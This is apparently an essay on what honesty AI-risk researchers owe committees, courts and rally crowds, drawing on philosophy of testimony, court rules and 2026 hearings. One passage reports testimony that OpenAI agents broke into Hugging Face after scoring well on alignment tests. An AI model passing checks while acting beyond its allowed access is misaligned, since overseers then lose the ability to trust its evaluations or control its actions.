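Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, points out that nobody can openly practise well-leading. A scientist who explained that she had exaggerated because her audience would misunderstand the real figure would undo the effect. The practice therefore depends on concealment and on an audience that already trusts her, and it does most harm where people are already suspicious. It reminds Moore of a 1961 survey of American doctors, about 90% of whom preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, in some cases because of unsubstantiated fears of suicide. He also quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that his colleagues argue freely about trade agreements in seminars but drop their doubts in public to avoid giving "the barbarians" arguments to use. An AI researcher who never mentions the 5% median because industry lobbyists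 might use it is doing the same.

Moore accepts that people with no scientific background may misjudge science, but he answers that they seldom judge it alone. They rely on legislators, journalists and campaigning groups who have studied the matter on their behalf. After Climategate, for example, several bodies, including a committee of the British parliament, investigated the scientists. Moore thinks such intermediaries may even improve the science, as AIDS activists may have done when they criticised the design of clinical trials. He admits that people must still decide which intermediaries to trust. But his argument points to a harm that John overlooks, because a scientist who shades the truth in public also shades it for the intermediaries, who are best placed to notice when experts are wrong.

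Figdor, a philosopher and former news journalist, thinks John has left out a third judgment. Listeners also have to rank scientific institutions above competing sources. Scientists could more or less take this ranking for granted in the mid-twentieth century. Now they have to earn it, and she thinks they can do so by being open. Her evidence comes mostly from newspapers. The New York Times, for example, now explains to readers how it verifies war reports and why it withholds a source's name. This shows that editors expect openness to win trust, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

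Figdor makes a better point about the shepherd. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as tools for the speaker's purposes, and she replies that the shepherd does this too, however good his purpose. The shepherd also takes a decision away from the townspeople. If they had known there was only one wolf, they might have sent two people with dogs and left everyone else at work. Legislators similarly have to weigh the danger from AI against the cost of each measure against it, and they can't do that if a witness has inflated the estimate of the danger for their benefit.

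Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's view as a form of paternalism. He argues that experts can hold positions of public trust legitimately only if they earn people's reliance through sincerity, openness and honesty. On this account, the role adds obligations, because a scientist who agrees to advise a government asks for trust that a stranger with the same opinions doesn't. A code of ethics that the British government issued for scientists in 2007 is similarly demanding. It includes the instruction "do not knowingly mislead, or allow others to be misled, about scientific matters". The ban on allowing others to be misled is a duty of candor, since a scientist could break it by keeping silent.

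### Whether openness costs trust

Much of this argument depends on how openness affects trust, and the critics can't assume that the facts are on their side. In *Lying increases trust in science*, Hyde tries to explain why transparency seems to raise trust in science in some cases and lower it in others. He argues that people trust scientists more when they are open about good news and less when they are open about bad news. It seems to follow that scientists could maximise trust by having only good news to report, and that they might have to lie to do so.

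Hyde regards the result as a serious problem, although the title makes it sound like an endorsement of shading. He blames it on the public's belief that science is infallible, and he recommends better education and communication to correct it. His finding also concerns how much people trust scientists, not whether they should. A researcher who hides a failed experiment may well keep her audience's trust, but for a bad reason.

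Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), an article on a bioethics blog, argues that trust erodes when people suspect experts of withholding information for their own good. This is compatible with what Hyde says, because he compares scientists who disclose bad news with scientists who have none to disclose, while the article is about concealment that people have begun to notice. A scientist tempted to shade the truth has to consider both possibilities, and how likely she is to be found out. An AI researcher who shades the truth is likely to be found out, because AI researchers write so much in public that anyone can compare their testimony with their forum posts.

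*Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication* (Intemann, 2024) centres on the distinction between trust and deserved trust. Intemann says people have good reason to trust experts when they have good reason to think them competent, reliable in their methods, honest, and concerned for the public's welfare. She applies this to moral and political values, which influence research more than many people realise. For example, scientists assessing whether a chemical is toxic have to decide whether it would be worse to miss a real danger or to raise a false alarm, and they can't settle that by experiment.

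If scientists admit to such choices, some listeners will conclude that the research is biased, because they think science should contain no values. Intemann replies that this loss of trust would rest on a mistake, and that scientists who hide their values leave the mistake uncorrected and look dishonest when someone finds out. She asks scientists to disclose the value judgments that could reasonably change what listeners believe or do, since they can't list every one in a complicated study and don't always notice their own. The researcher makes at least one such judgment when she tells the committee that a 15% risk is too high to accept. She is weighing possible extinction against the benefits of faster progress, and she should say that legislators may weigh them differently. The 15% is her estimate as a scientist, but the committee has as much standing as she does to judge what to do about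 it.

Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, makes the most careful recent defence of shading and tries to repair John's argument by adding conditions. In the 1980s scientists discovered that the ozone layer was thinning badly over Antarctica. At least one reviewer objected to the word "hole" in a paper on the thinning, because some ozone remained. But NASA then produced satellite pictures that grouped the measurements into broad bands of colour, which made the thin region look like a sharp-edged gap. Lepoutre argues that this exaggeration helped the public grasp a real danger and support phasing out the chemicals responsible, and that it would have helped even people who took the hole literally.

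Lepoutre would allow a falsehood like this only if it teaches more than it hides, and only if scientists could not achieve as much by telling the truth. They are most likely to be in that position when the subject is complicated and urgent, the public knows little about it, and other influential speakers are spreading confusion. A worried AI researcher will probably think her subject fits this description. She would still fail Lepoutre's test if she exaggerated the chance of extinction, because the ozone picture exaggerated something scientists had measured, and no one has measured that chance. But she may simplify, for example by telling the committee that companies "train" AI models and leaving out the mathematics, because this does not harm her listeners.

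### Reports that many scientists sign

Lepoutre's other main example is a panel of climate scientists estimating how far the sea will rise. Most of their estimates are close together, but one member's is far higher or lower. She agrees to keep quiet so that the panel can publish a single figure as its position. No sentence in the report is false, since the panel has adopted that figure, but readers will think the members agree more than they do. Lepoutre thinks this can be justified when the public would wrongly treat any disagreement as a sign of bad science and so reject a well-supported conclusion.

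The International AI Safety Report has handled disagreement differently. Its roughly one hundred contributing experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, differ greatly on how dangerous AI is. The 2026 edition gives no collective probability that people will lose control of AI systems. It describes expert opinion ranging from those who find such scenarios implausible to those who find them likely enough, given how bad they would be, to deserve attention.

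A contributor can put her name to that passage whether her own figure is 1% or 50%, because it asserts only that experts disagree, and she knows that they do. Signing it satisfies even the strictest rule of assertion. Buckwalter similarly recommends that co-authors who can't agree weaken the main claim until all of them believe it. He mentions "adversarial collaborations", in which scientists with opposing views design a study together and publish only what each of them can accept. But a text that everybody can believe may not tell a legislator much. She learns that the experts are divided, but not how many hold each opinion or which of them have the better arguments.

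Other passages in a long report will be harder for some contributors to accept, and philosophers have suggested several ways to justify their signing it anyway. According to one theory that Buckwalter discusses, a group can believe something that some of its members don't, so a collective report can be sincere even when a contributor disagrees with part of it. He also suggests that when hundreds or thousands of people write together, nobody can practically check that each believes every main claim, and that this may excuse a breach of the rule. John would say that only the panel's procedures matter. Readers can't learn from any of these answers what a particular contributor thinks, and many will assume from her name on the cover that she agrees with the whole report.

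She can correct that assumption without withdrawing her name. A signature can mean that the report is a fair account of the evidence and that the group reached its conclusions properly, and the editors could say so at the front. When she presents the report to a committee, she can introduce its judgments with "the report concludes", since much of it will concern research outside her specialty. If a committee member asks what she thinks, she should give her 15% and add that many of her co-authors would give a different number.

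## What does an expert witness owe a court or a legislature?

Monday's committee invited the researcher to help it decide whether to restrict AI development. Its members will rely partly on what she tells them, and few of them could read a machine-learning paper closely enough to catch a mistake. If she misleads them, any law they pass will also bind people who never heard her speak. Saturday's client depends on her too, but his decisions don't bind anyone else.

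Legislators have staff and can call other witnesses, which gives them some protection, especially against false statements. Omissions are harder to catch because the listener has to suspect that something is missing. A legislator who has never heard of the 2023 survey of AI researchers won't ask what its median was. English civil courts have the same problem, even though opposing lawyers cross-examine the experts, so they make each expert responsible for what she leaves out.

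### What courts require

The modern duties of expert witnesses in England come from a 1993 judgment about the Ikarian Reefer, a cargo ship that ran aground and caught fire. The insurers refused to pay because they believed the owners had wrecked the ship on purpose. The trial judge, Peter Cresswell, complained that some of the expert witnesses had misunderstood their job and so made the trial longer, and he listed what experts owe a court. Experts should give an independent opinion and never argue one side's case. They should state their assumptions, take account of facts that count against their conclusion, and call an opinion provisional if the data behind it are thin.

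The court rules for civil cases in England and Wales now contain most of his list. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, an expert must help the court on matters within her expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay her. Its *Practice Direction 35* adds several duties of candor. An expert should say when a question falls outside her expertise and when she has too little information to reach a definite view. If there is a range of opinion, her report must summarise it and give reasons for her own position. If she later changes her mind about something important, she has to tell all the parties without delay.

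Under these rules, the researcher who said "roughly one in seven" on Monday would also have had to say how far other specialists' estimates differ from hers, and that some specialists refuse to give one. If she revised her estimate to 5% the following spring, she would have to tell the committee in writing.

The English rules also require sincerity. Each expert confirms in her report that it gives her "true and complete professional opinions", and she risks contempt proceedings if she includes a false statement that she doesn't honestly believe. An expert who can't believe what her evidence supports would have to report both views and explain why they differ, which leaves little room for Jennifer Lackey's selfless assertions. But sincerity isn't enough. The Expert Witness Institute describes a 2023 family case in which a medical expert, who may have been sincere, failed to help the court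 by trying to make the evidence about a child's injuries fit the expert's own conclusions.

These duties come with giving evidence. The UK Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) does not apply to experts hired only for advice, but it covers them once a party asks them to prepare or give evidence. A scientist could therefore spend March privately helping a company find weak points in its opponent's case and then, if asked to give evidence in April, owe the judge a fair summary of the whole field. Her role would have changed, but so would her listener, from a client who knows she is on its side to a judge who needs her to be impartial. The example therefore fits both of the rival accounts of where such duties come from.

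American federal courts rely more on the judge to keep bad opinions out. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 lets an expert give an opinion only if it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. An amendment in December 2023 requires the side that calls her to show that her opinion more likely than not meets these conditions. Rule 702 does not require her to volunteer anything. Opposing lawyers are supposed to bring out what she omits, and a separate rule helps them by requiring most paid experts to disclose before trial their fees and the facts they considered.

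A judge would probably exclude a researcher's p(doom) under Rule 702, because the researcher could not point to a tested method that produced it. Under the official notes to the 2023 amendment, forensic experts should not claim certainty when their methods are subjective. Legislatures hear opinions without this screening, so the witness has to do some of the judge's work herself by telling the committee how little supports her estimate.

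### What Congress requires

Congress demands much less of a witness. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement, or to conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". Courts have read the ban on concealment narrowly, rather than as a general duty of candor. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a former government official, because no law had required him to disclose the facts he kept back. In Congress the statute applies only to administrative matters and to investigations or reviews under a committee's authority, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers an ordinary hearing on a bill.

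If the researcher told a congressional inquiry that she put the risk at 5% when she really put it at 15%, that could in principle be a crime, though prosecutors would find it very hard to prove what she thought. Giving her 15% estimate without mentioning any surveys would almost certainly not be a crime.

A House of Representatives rule does cover omissions, but only those about a witness's interests. Witnesses from outside government must submit a curriculum vitae with their written testimony. They must also disclose any federal grants or contracts and any foreign government money related to the subject of the hearing, and say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in that subject. The funding disclosure does not cover private American money, whether it comes from a foundation that wants AI slowed down or a company that wants to sell it.

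None of these provisions requires a witness to tell Congress what other experts think. That doesn't show that a committee needs this information less than a judge does. Congress also hears from mayors, victims, trade unions and film stars, and a rule strict enough for scientists would silence many of them. The researcher still has the same moral reasons for candor as in an English court, because her listeners depend on her just as much.

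### Repeating what somebody else knows

Any witness learned most of what she knows from other people. Lackey thinks it is sometimes wrong for experts to pass such knowledge on. In her best-known case, an oncologist, Matilda, has the day off when a patient's test results arrive. A competent medical student reviews them and has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Lackey accepts that Matilda knows he has it, but thinks she was still wrong to state it flatly, because an oncologist should be able to give at least part of the justification for a diagnosis she delivers.

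In another of Lackey's cases, a House committee wants to know why the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. A NASA manager called Smith, who has been neglecting his work, learns from a colleague on the morning of his testimony that an O-ring seal failed. He tells the committee that this was the cause. His testimony is true, but he can't explain it, and Lackey thinks the committee would rightly feel cheated when it found out.

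In *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, Bird and Hills (2024) answer that science could not function if experts had to follow Lackey's rule. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the public about infections, new variants and vaccines, although his colleagues and other organisations had done nearly all the analysis. He spoke as an expert, and nobody thought he should have checked it all himself. Bird and Hills also argue that Lackey's view has an absurd consequence. It would allow Matilda to tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, and to agree that whatever Nancy knows is true, but forbid her to tell him that he has cancer.

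Bird and Hills then vary the committee case. Jones, an engineer, is testifying about a nuclear reactor that uses O-rings, and when a member asks for an example of an O-ring failing, she mentions Challenger. She has never studied the disaster and, like Smith, is relying on close colleagues who have. She makes the same statement he did, yet nothing seems wrong with it. Bird and Hills explain the difference by what the committee expected. It had invited Smith, with notice, to use his expertise on exactly this question, while Jones was only illustrating a point about something else. Benton, in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, makes a similar change to the hospital case. If Nancy, now a fully qualified oncologist, sits in on the appointment and can answer Derek's questions, Matilda's announcement no longer seems improper, although she knows no more than before.

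Bird and Hills have the stronger argument. Smith could have avoided the problem by saying "a colleague who has studied the data tells me that an O-ring failed", which would have corrected the committee's assumption about where his knowledge came from. Bird and Hills' explanation also supports the view that a single standard of honesty applies to everybody.

Suppose a legislator asks the researcher whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a deadly virus. She has heard from biologists that it could. Lackey's rule doesn't restrict her here, because it applies only to experts on the question and she isn't a biologist. But the committee may mistake her for one. Bird and Hills point out that Smith's credentials are evidence that he is reliable when he uses his own technical skills, but not that he is a good judge of whom to believe. This applies even more strongly to a machine-learning researcher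 choosing which biologists to believe. She should say who told her, and add what she can judge for herself, such as how easily users get round a chatbot's refusals.

The committee may next ask her whether China would overtake the United States during a pause in AI development. Bird and Hills defend experts who repeat what a colleague knows, but specialists on China can only guess at this, so she may have no knowledge to pass on. She may have a strong opinion, since AI researchers discuss the question constantly, but she should tell the committee that it's an amateur's opinion.

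She can't keep these subjects entirely out of her own estimate, though. Her 15% depends partly on how likely she thinks governments are to step in, which is a political question. The figure she gives the committee as an expert on AI is therefore partly a layperson's guess.

### How witnesses have spoken about extinction

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal quoted an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, then told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was and that they ought to find out. Blumenthal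 asked again, and Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Altman's remarks about jobs may have been sincere, but they left the senator with a mistaken idea of what Altman's own sentence meant, and another witness had to point this out.

Witnesses in 2026 have been much blunter. On 5 October the New York City Council heard from three former employees of AI companies, two of them under subpoena. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, came voluntarily. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that Coxon thought humanity more likely than not to lose control of AI "on the current path", and that this "could end in human extinction". He carefully presented this as his own opinion, conditional on present trends, and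 applied "more likely than not" to the loss of control, saying only that extinction could follow. A council member who merged the two claims would think Coxon put the chance of extinction above 50%.

Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". A council that heard only from Turner and Coxon would not know that both their estimates are far above the 5% median from the 2023 survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, focused instead on why companies might not notice that their safety work had failed. He cited OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after getting "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, which measure whether agents behave as their makers intend.

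Coxon's testimony mixed first-hand observation with forecasting. He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. The council can test those claims by asking his former colleagues, but it has no comparable way to test his forecast that humanity will lose control. An expert witness in an English court has to make clear in her report which facts she knows herself, and legislators would benefit if their witnesses did the same.

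The council's speaker, Julie Menin, also asked staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk in the worst case. None of them could, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was remotely acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026).

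The companies had mostly sent policy staff, and the job titles in Chen (2026), *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, suggest that only Anthropic's Logan Graham, who heads its Frontier Red Team, had a technical role. As a head of policy, Dwyer may have been respecting the limits of her expertise when she said she didn't know the probability of catastrophe. But she then answered firmly on how much risk is acceptable, which the council's members are at least as entitled to judge as she is. She reasonably argued that if every plausible probability leads to the same policy, nobody needs to settle on a number. That argument works for modest measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, which might be worth having at 1% as well as at 20%, but it works less well for measures that would cost a great deal.

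Senators had been considering such measures the month before. Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a pause in AI development, invited his colleagues to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. Curi (2026, *Scoop*) names the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

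Critics who watch a public hearing can write to the committee to correct a one-sided witness, but they cannot correct what they did not hear in a private briefing. If none of the speakers at a private briefing is a sceptic, each has more reason to explain what sceptics think, because the senators may not hear it from anyone else before they vote.

### Whether to volunteer a probability

If nobody asks the researcher for her probability estimate, she could describe the dangers of AI without giving it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, offer the best reasons for leaving it out. They argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and scientists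 can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from past impacts and physics. Forecasters have neither a record nor a theory for extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published figures as little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't make someone's estimate of AI risk reliable, because forecasters earn such records on much more ordinary questions. Bad forecasts of rare events are also almost impossible to catch. Someone who says 1% whenever the true chance is one in a million will look right nearly every time, although her figure is ten thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government owes people reasons they could accept when it restricts what they may do, and that an expert's hunch isn't such a reason. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even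 if the risk turned out to be negligible.

The committee may also misunderstand the number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that inside an AI company a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe with its next aircraft. But if the researcher really thinks there is a 15% chance that everyone will die, a legislator who reacts with alarm has understood her correctly.

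The case for volunteering the number is that the committee will form an impression of her view either way. If she speaks only of "a serious risk", one member may think she means 1% and another 60%. Conditional warnings can also leave the speaker's overall estimate unclear. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. That is useful to a legislator because it identifies something a law could change, but it doesn't include how likely he thinks companies are to build superintelligence that way.

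Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when legislators would treat her 15% as a measurement and calculate from it. It is a much weaker reason for her not to tell them what she thinks and how little support it has. Their advice to choose policies that make sense at any level of risk also doesn't help with a proposal as drastic as a ban on superintelligence, which few people would support if they thought the danger negligible. Legislators considering such a ban have to judge how likely the danger is, however poor the available estimates are, and they are better off knowing what their witness believes.

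A witness who testifies about extinction should volunteer her estimate of its probability, because without it the committee will probably misjudge how worried she is. If the hearing is about deepfakes or school software, she can leave it out, since nobody will infer her estimate from her silence. A witness convinced by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against such estimates may decline to give one even when asked, provided she explains why. She shouldn't tell the committee that no meaningful figure exists and then quote her own to colleagues.

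### A model answer

Suppose the chair asks the researcher how dangerous she thinks AI is. She might reply:

> I think there's about a 15% chance of AI causing human extinction this century. That's a judgment rather than a calculation, and another careful person could look at the same evidence and say 2% or 40%. I'm worried mainly because companies are trying to build systems more capable than we are, and we don't yet have a reliable way to check what such a system will do once it has the chance to act against us. I work on the second of these problems. Most AI researchers seem to be less worried than I am. In a big 2023 survey, their median answer was 5%, and that covered a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. People who specialise in AI safety tend to go higher, and some of my colleagues think nobody should be giving you a number at all. My figure also depends on what governments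 do and on how hard it is to make a biological weapon. I'm not an expert on either, so I'd suggest asking people who are. It's for you to decide how much risk is too much.

This takes a little over a minute to say. If the chair gives her only fifteen seconds, she should keep the words "my own estimate", the 15% and the survey's 5%, and offer to send the rest in writing. A member who wants something firmer may ask, "So there's a one-in-seven chance we all die?" The arithmetic is about right, but a better reply than "yes" is "That's my best guess, and most people in my field would give you a lower one."

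## How one-sided may a campaigner be?

The answer the researcher gave Monday's committee would not move the crowd at Wednesday's rally. She has ten minutes to win support for a law that would slow AI development, and she tells the crowd that AI could kill everyone they love. She means it, since she puts the chance at 15%, which is high enough to justify "could". She doesn't mention the survey in which the median AI researcher said 5%, the scientists who think the danger is overblown, or anything AI might do for medicine. A witness who left out that much would have failed the committee. Most people expect such omissions from a campaigner and don't think less of her for them. They may be right, but the usual reason for thinking so is weaker than it seems.

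### The comparison with lawyers

The usual argument for letting campaigners be one-sided comes from the courtroom. Each lawyer brings up whatever helps their own side, and the jury, having heard both, should get closer to the truth than if each lawyer had tried to be fair. Neither lawyer has to believe their own case. A defence lawyer who made the prosecutor's points would betray her client and might also make the verdict less reliable.

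Most American states base their rules of conduct for lawyers on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). According to the preamble to the model rules, a lawyer can argue zealously for her client and still assume that justice is being done "when an opposing party is well represented". Under the rules and their official comments, which appear in full in ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), she may argue a position she expects to lose, as long as she can make a good-faith argument for it. She needn't give the court an impartial account of the law or vouch for her own evidence.

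Rule 3.3 still limits what a lawyer can say in court. She must not knowingly tell the court anything false or offer evidence she knows to be false. If she discovers that something important she said earlier was false, she has to correct it. If a binding precedent goes directly against her client and the other side's lawyer has missed it, she has to point it out.

Rule 4.1 covers what she says to everyone else while representing a client. It forbids knowingly false statements about anything important. She has no general duty to tell her opponents facts that would help them, but under the official comment, a half-truth or an omission can amount to a false statement. The rule allows some leeway in bargaining. A lawyer who says her client won't settle for less than a million dollars, when he would take half that, hasn't broken the rule, because negotiators don't treat such remarks as statements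 of fact.

These limits already rule out some things campaigners do. If the researcher quotes experts on the chance of a "catastrophe" to a crowd still thinking about extinction, she tells the kind of half-truth that the comment to Rule 4.1 describes. A lawyer couldn't do that for a client, so she can't defend it by comparing herself to a lawyer.

The comparison also fails on sincerity. Rule 3.4 forbids a lawyer at trial from giving her personal opinion on whether her side's cause is just, a witness is honest or the accused is guilty. Jurors never hear what she believes, so she can't mislead them about it. A campaigner, by contrast, tells the crowd that she lies awake worrying about her children, and this moves them partly because she is a scientist who knows the subject. Once she offers her own fear as a reason to act, she can't also claim a lawyer's freedom to argue for things she doesn't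 believe.

### When nobody is there to answer

A lawyer sometimes has to ask a judge for an emergency order before the other side can get to court. Rule 3.3 then requires her to tell the judge every important fact she knows that he needs for an informed decision, including facts that hurt her client. The official comment explains that no opponent is present to supply them. Lawyers are allowed to be one-sided because someone else will speak for the other side, so they have much less freedom to be one-sided when nobody will.

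Wednesday's rally has no opposing speaker, and Bernie Sanders's private briefing for senators had none either, as far as the list of speakers shows. Under the ABA's Rule 3.9, a lawyer who appears for a client at an official hearing of a legislature must disclose that she represents someone, and must follow most of the rules against deceiving a court. But she doesn't have to volunteer damaging facts when the other side is absent, as she would before a judge. Lobbyists who aren't lawyers don't have to follow even Rule 3.9. These gaps seem to reflect the limits of what a lawyers' association can regulate more than a considered view that senators need less help than judges.

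Prosecutors have heavier duties than other trial lawyers. Rule 3.8 requires them to give the defence any evidence they know of that tends to show the accused is innocent, and the comment calls a prosecutor "a minister of justice" and not simply an advocate. A defence lawyer's silence is excusable partly because she has undertaken to protect a particular client who may go to prison. A campaigner against human extinction has no such client. She claims to speak for everyone, including the people she is addressing and those who think she is wrong, which puts her closer to the prosecutor.

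How one-sided a campaigner may be may also depend on who is in the crowd. Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to be candid when they advise clients. The comment allows a lawyer to keep up a client's morale and to put bad news "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits", but not to withhold it because the client won't like it. A lawyer may therefore tell the jury that the prosecution's case is weak, then tell her client privately that he will probably lose.

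Most people at a rally came because they already support the cause. The organisers will ask them to give money or their weekends, and perhaps to risk arrest outside a company's offices. That makes them more like the client than the jury. A student thinking of leaving university to campaign full time needs to know that the researcher's figure is 15%, that most people in her field would give a lower one, and how likely she thinks the law is to pass. She doesn't have to include all of this in a speech, but if he asks her afterwards, she owes him roughly what she told the committee.

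### Whether a role can excuse deception

Even if campaigning were just like arguing in court, the comparison would help campaigners only if lawyers are right to argue as they do. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) doubts that they are. He studies jobs in which people deliberately work against each other, such as law, business and electoral politics, and argues that a role ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong.

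Applbaum imagines a political strategist who distorts a rival's record to turn voters against her. The strategist might argue that voters expect politicians to deceive them. Applbaum accepts that this may be true but says it justifies very little. The voters' consent would justify the deception, but they haven't given it. The strategist might also argue that the rules of politics permit smears, or that the job requires them. But a permitted smear can still be unfair, and a job description doesn't by itself create a moral duty to follow it.

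Campaigners also can't justify deceiving people by saying the other side will do it anyway, though those who think AI companies mislead the public may be tempted to. A second deception doesn't cancel the first, because a voter who has heard one side call the risk zero and the other call it certain has no reason to settle on the right figure in between.

Professionals sometimes reply that outsiders misdescribe their work. On this view, a lawyer who persuades a jury of something she thinks is false isn't lying, because within the practice of law this counts as advocacy. Applbaum answers that an act can fit two descriptions at once. His most extreme case is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for Louis XVI, beheaded him after the Revolution, and then executed members of one defeated faction after another. Sanson was highly professional, but that doesn't settle whether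 he should have done the job.

Applbaum uses "lie" for any deliberate attempt to make people believe what the speaker knows to be false. Most people would call much of that misleading rather than lying, but his argument works equally well with the milder word. It works less well against one-sidedness in general. If listeners expect a campaigner to leave out the other side's case and allow for it, they don't end up with a false belief, so she needs no special permission. But if they know in general that campaigners leave things out and can't tell what is missing, they can still be misled, just as people who know that some of their emails are frauds still fall for them.

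He also argues that anyone who says partisans on both sides produce a good result together has to explain how. He says it may be healthy for a society to contain many conflicting opinions, but that this gives nobody a reason to spread an opinion they think is false.

### What AI campaigning lacks

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 was about as close to a trial as AI politics has come. The bill, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated the developers of the largest AI systems. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, called his proposals "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards". Opponents attacked them for months. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had the text of the bill, a staff to read it and plenty of advice from both sides, then made the decision to veto it.

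Nobody in this contest could strike out a false claim or punish the person who made it, as a judge can. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), published three days before Newsom's deadline, accused opponents of misdescribing several provisions, including which developers the bill covered and what would count as perjury. That is one commentator's view of one side, but anybody could check it against the bill. A governor has no such text to consult when a campaigner says the risk of extinction is 80% and a lobbyist says it is zero.

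The sides don't have equal access to the evidence either. In a lawsuit, each party can usually demand relevant documents from the other. AI companies hold many of the test results that would show how dangerous their models are, and campaigners can't make them hand these over. It's harder to say whether the two sides are evenly matched overall. The companies have the money and the inside knowledge, but some very famous scientists support the campaigners.

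An even match wouldn't help much anyway unless the same people heard both sides. Jurors have to sit through the whole trial, but someone who comes to Wednesday's rally may never hear a sceptic, and someone who gets his views from an investor's podcast may never hear the researcher.

Jurors also learn the rules, because judges routinely tell them that what the lawyers say isn't evidence. Nobody tells a crowd this, although people can at least see that they are at a rally. Experiments would be needed to show how far they discount what they hear there. The audience is more likely to be misled when the researcher appears on television and the presenter introduces her only as an AI scientist. Rule 4.3 offers a sensible approach for lawyers in a similar position. A lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer can't suggest that she is neutral, and if he misunderstands her role, she has to try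 to correct him. The researcher can do this by briefly saying which campaign she belongs to.

None of this obliges her to give a balanced lecture at the rally, because the crowd can go home and think it over, whereas a judge's emergency order binds somebody that afternoon. But she can't count on an opponent to correct a false impression she has created. She could say "Plenty of my colleagues think I'm too worried, and I hope they're right" in a few seconds, and I doubt it would lose her any supporters.

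### Whether hiding a belief is lying

AI risk campaigners have argued fiercely among themselves about a different kind of omission, playing down one's own view because it sounds too extreme. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, accused many of their allies of lying in this way. They had been asking people whether the world should halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. They said too many agreed in private that a halt would be best but thought it politically hopeless. In public, these people pushed for something milder, avoided saying anything false, and kept quiet about the halt so that officials would keep taking them seriously.

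The dispute was about responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises to take particular precautions as its models become more capable. Leahy and Alfour complained that people who privately wanted a halt supported these policies much more loudly than they supported a halt. In Leahy and Alfour's view, hiding a belief in a way that "predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the speaker intends.

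Their best argument is that people who hide their views discourage others from speaking. When Leahy and Alfour called for a halt, people told them they were a minority and most of the AI safety community disagreed. An official who wants to know what experts think can only count the ones who speak. Each person who hides her support for a halt makes the open supporters look more eccentric, which gives the next person a stronger reason to hide hers.

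One reader objected that the essay wins its argument by redefining "lie." People don't usually call it a lie when somebody keeps a belief to herself, the reader said, and the essay could have used "mislead" instead. The reader compared this to someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it has a chance of passing. In the reader's view, that isn't dishonest unless she conceals her preference for $20 elsewhere.

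The objection to the word "lie" seems right, since a lie requires the speaker to assert something she disbelieves. But misleading people about a danger to their lives is serious even if it isn't lying. The wage example is more useful. Nobody who hears a campaigner ask for $15 concludes that she would oppose $20, but they might well if she called $15 the reasonable middle way between greedy employers and utopians. Leahy and Alfour point out that ARC, a research group that promoted scaling policies, described them as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. That phrase is ambiguous, because "pragmatic" may only mean that a moratorium wasn't going to happen.

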